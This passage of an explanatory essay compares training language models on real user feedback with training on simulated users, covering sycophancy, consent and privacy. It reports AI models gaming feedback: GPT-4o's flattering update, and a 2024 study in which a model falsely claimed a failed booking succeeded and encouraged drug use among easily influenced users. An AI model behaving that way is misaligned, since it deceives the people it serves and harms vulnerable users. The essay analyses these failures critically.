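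Before release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of users in an A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company finished the release on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. It has since said it would block a release over such concerns even if the A/B results were good.

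The A/B test failed because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. Cursor's test has a similar weakness if kept edits and complaints also help determine Composer's reward. An independent measure, such as an expert review of a sample of kept edits, would give better evidence.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help with flattery, which people may come to dislike, but is less likely to help with errors they never discover.

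If a model makes an error with probability $e$, the user notices it with probability $q$, and each noticed error costs $c$ points, the expected penalty is

$$e \times q \times c.$$

Training can reduce how often users correct the model by making errors rarer or harder to notice. The reward may even count an unnoticed error as a success.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

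In another task, people asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behaviour such as drug use. Only some users rewarded encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were easily influenced. Even when these users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety training helped little. Using other models to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

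The experiment shows why a good average rating can hide harm to a small group. It doesn't show how often such harm would happen in a current product, because the researchers designed these users to reward harm and the model is now old.

Real users are also a selected group. WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, and Cursor's are people who write software. People who stop using a product give no further feedback, so if the most dissatisfied users leave, complaints fall even if the model hasn't improved. Random assignment protects a short A/B test from this problem, but a developer who tracks the complaint rate over months could still be misled. People who have never used the product have no influence on the training, although its results may affect them. The town's bus passengers, for instance, would never see the officer's conversation with the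 model.

### Consent and privacy

Training on people's ordinary use of a model requires more than their permission to answer a request. The officer may be happy to let a model read the town's leasing contract today but not to let a company keep it for training. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how companies use such data. Liu and colleagues warn that models could leak private conversations they were trained on, and they ask others to use their method only for research. Neither of Cursor's posts on training from live use discusses consent.

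A user also can't consent for everyone mentioned in a conversation. The contract may contain the leasing company's confidential prices and the names of its staff. Meta's profiles raise a further concern because they combine many separate conversations into a description of one person. Deleting a message from the logs doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

Technical limits on access can protect privacy somewhat. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) trains on text records of the model's use, because a company's servers usually can't reach the systems where its customers run the model. But those records can also contain private information.

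Users may also be part of an experiment without realising it. A model has to try different behaviours to learn which work, so in live training some people get a worse response than the developer could have given them. That matters little for a code suggestion, but a lot for advice about drug use.

### Choosing between real and simulated users

| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little per conversation for a company with a popular product, but out of reach for most researchers | Mainly computing time, which more groups can afford |
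| Coverage | Requests that no developer would have thought of, but only from people who use the product | Any situation the developer can describe, including rare emergencies |
| Safety during training | Mistakes can damage people's work or mislead them | Mistakes harm nobody until release |
| Fidelity | Real reactions, though hard to interpret and blind to hidden errors | Often too polite and talkative, and may know the answer in advance |

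An untrained model makes the most mistakes, so it is safer to start with simulated users and tasks. Real users are more useful later, when the remaining faults are ones the developer didn't foresee. Cursor works roughly in this order, although its simulations copy the computer more than the person. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes large-scale reinforcement learning in a close copy of the Cursor environment, and the company uses live training to improve the version users already have.

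Users usually react to Composer's work within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, so that users respond less often but judge a finished result. Fewer reactions would slow training on real use, and longer tasks would make it harder to tell which of an agent's many actions caused a complaint.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with a method that could help with this. When the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to act without the hint more like it would have acted with the hint. This method is similar to Kleine Buening and colleagues', but uses a hint instead of the user's message. A developer could combine the two by turning real users' complaints into hints and placing them where the agent went wrong.

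Developers can also use real conversations to improve the simulator, as Suh and colleagues did, and can update it as people's requests change. The simulator can then give the model far more practice than the original conversations would.

None of these combinations penalises an error the user doesn't notice. Penalising these errors requires a reward that uses information the user lacks, such as the results of hidden tests for code or an expert's review of a sample of the work users accepted.
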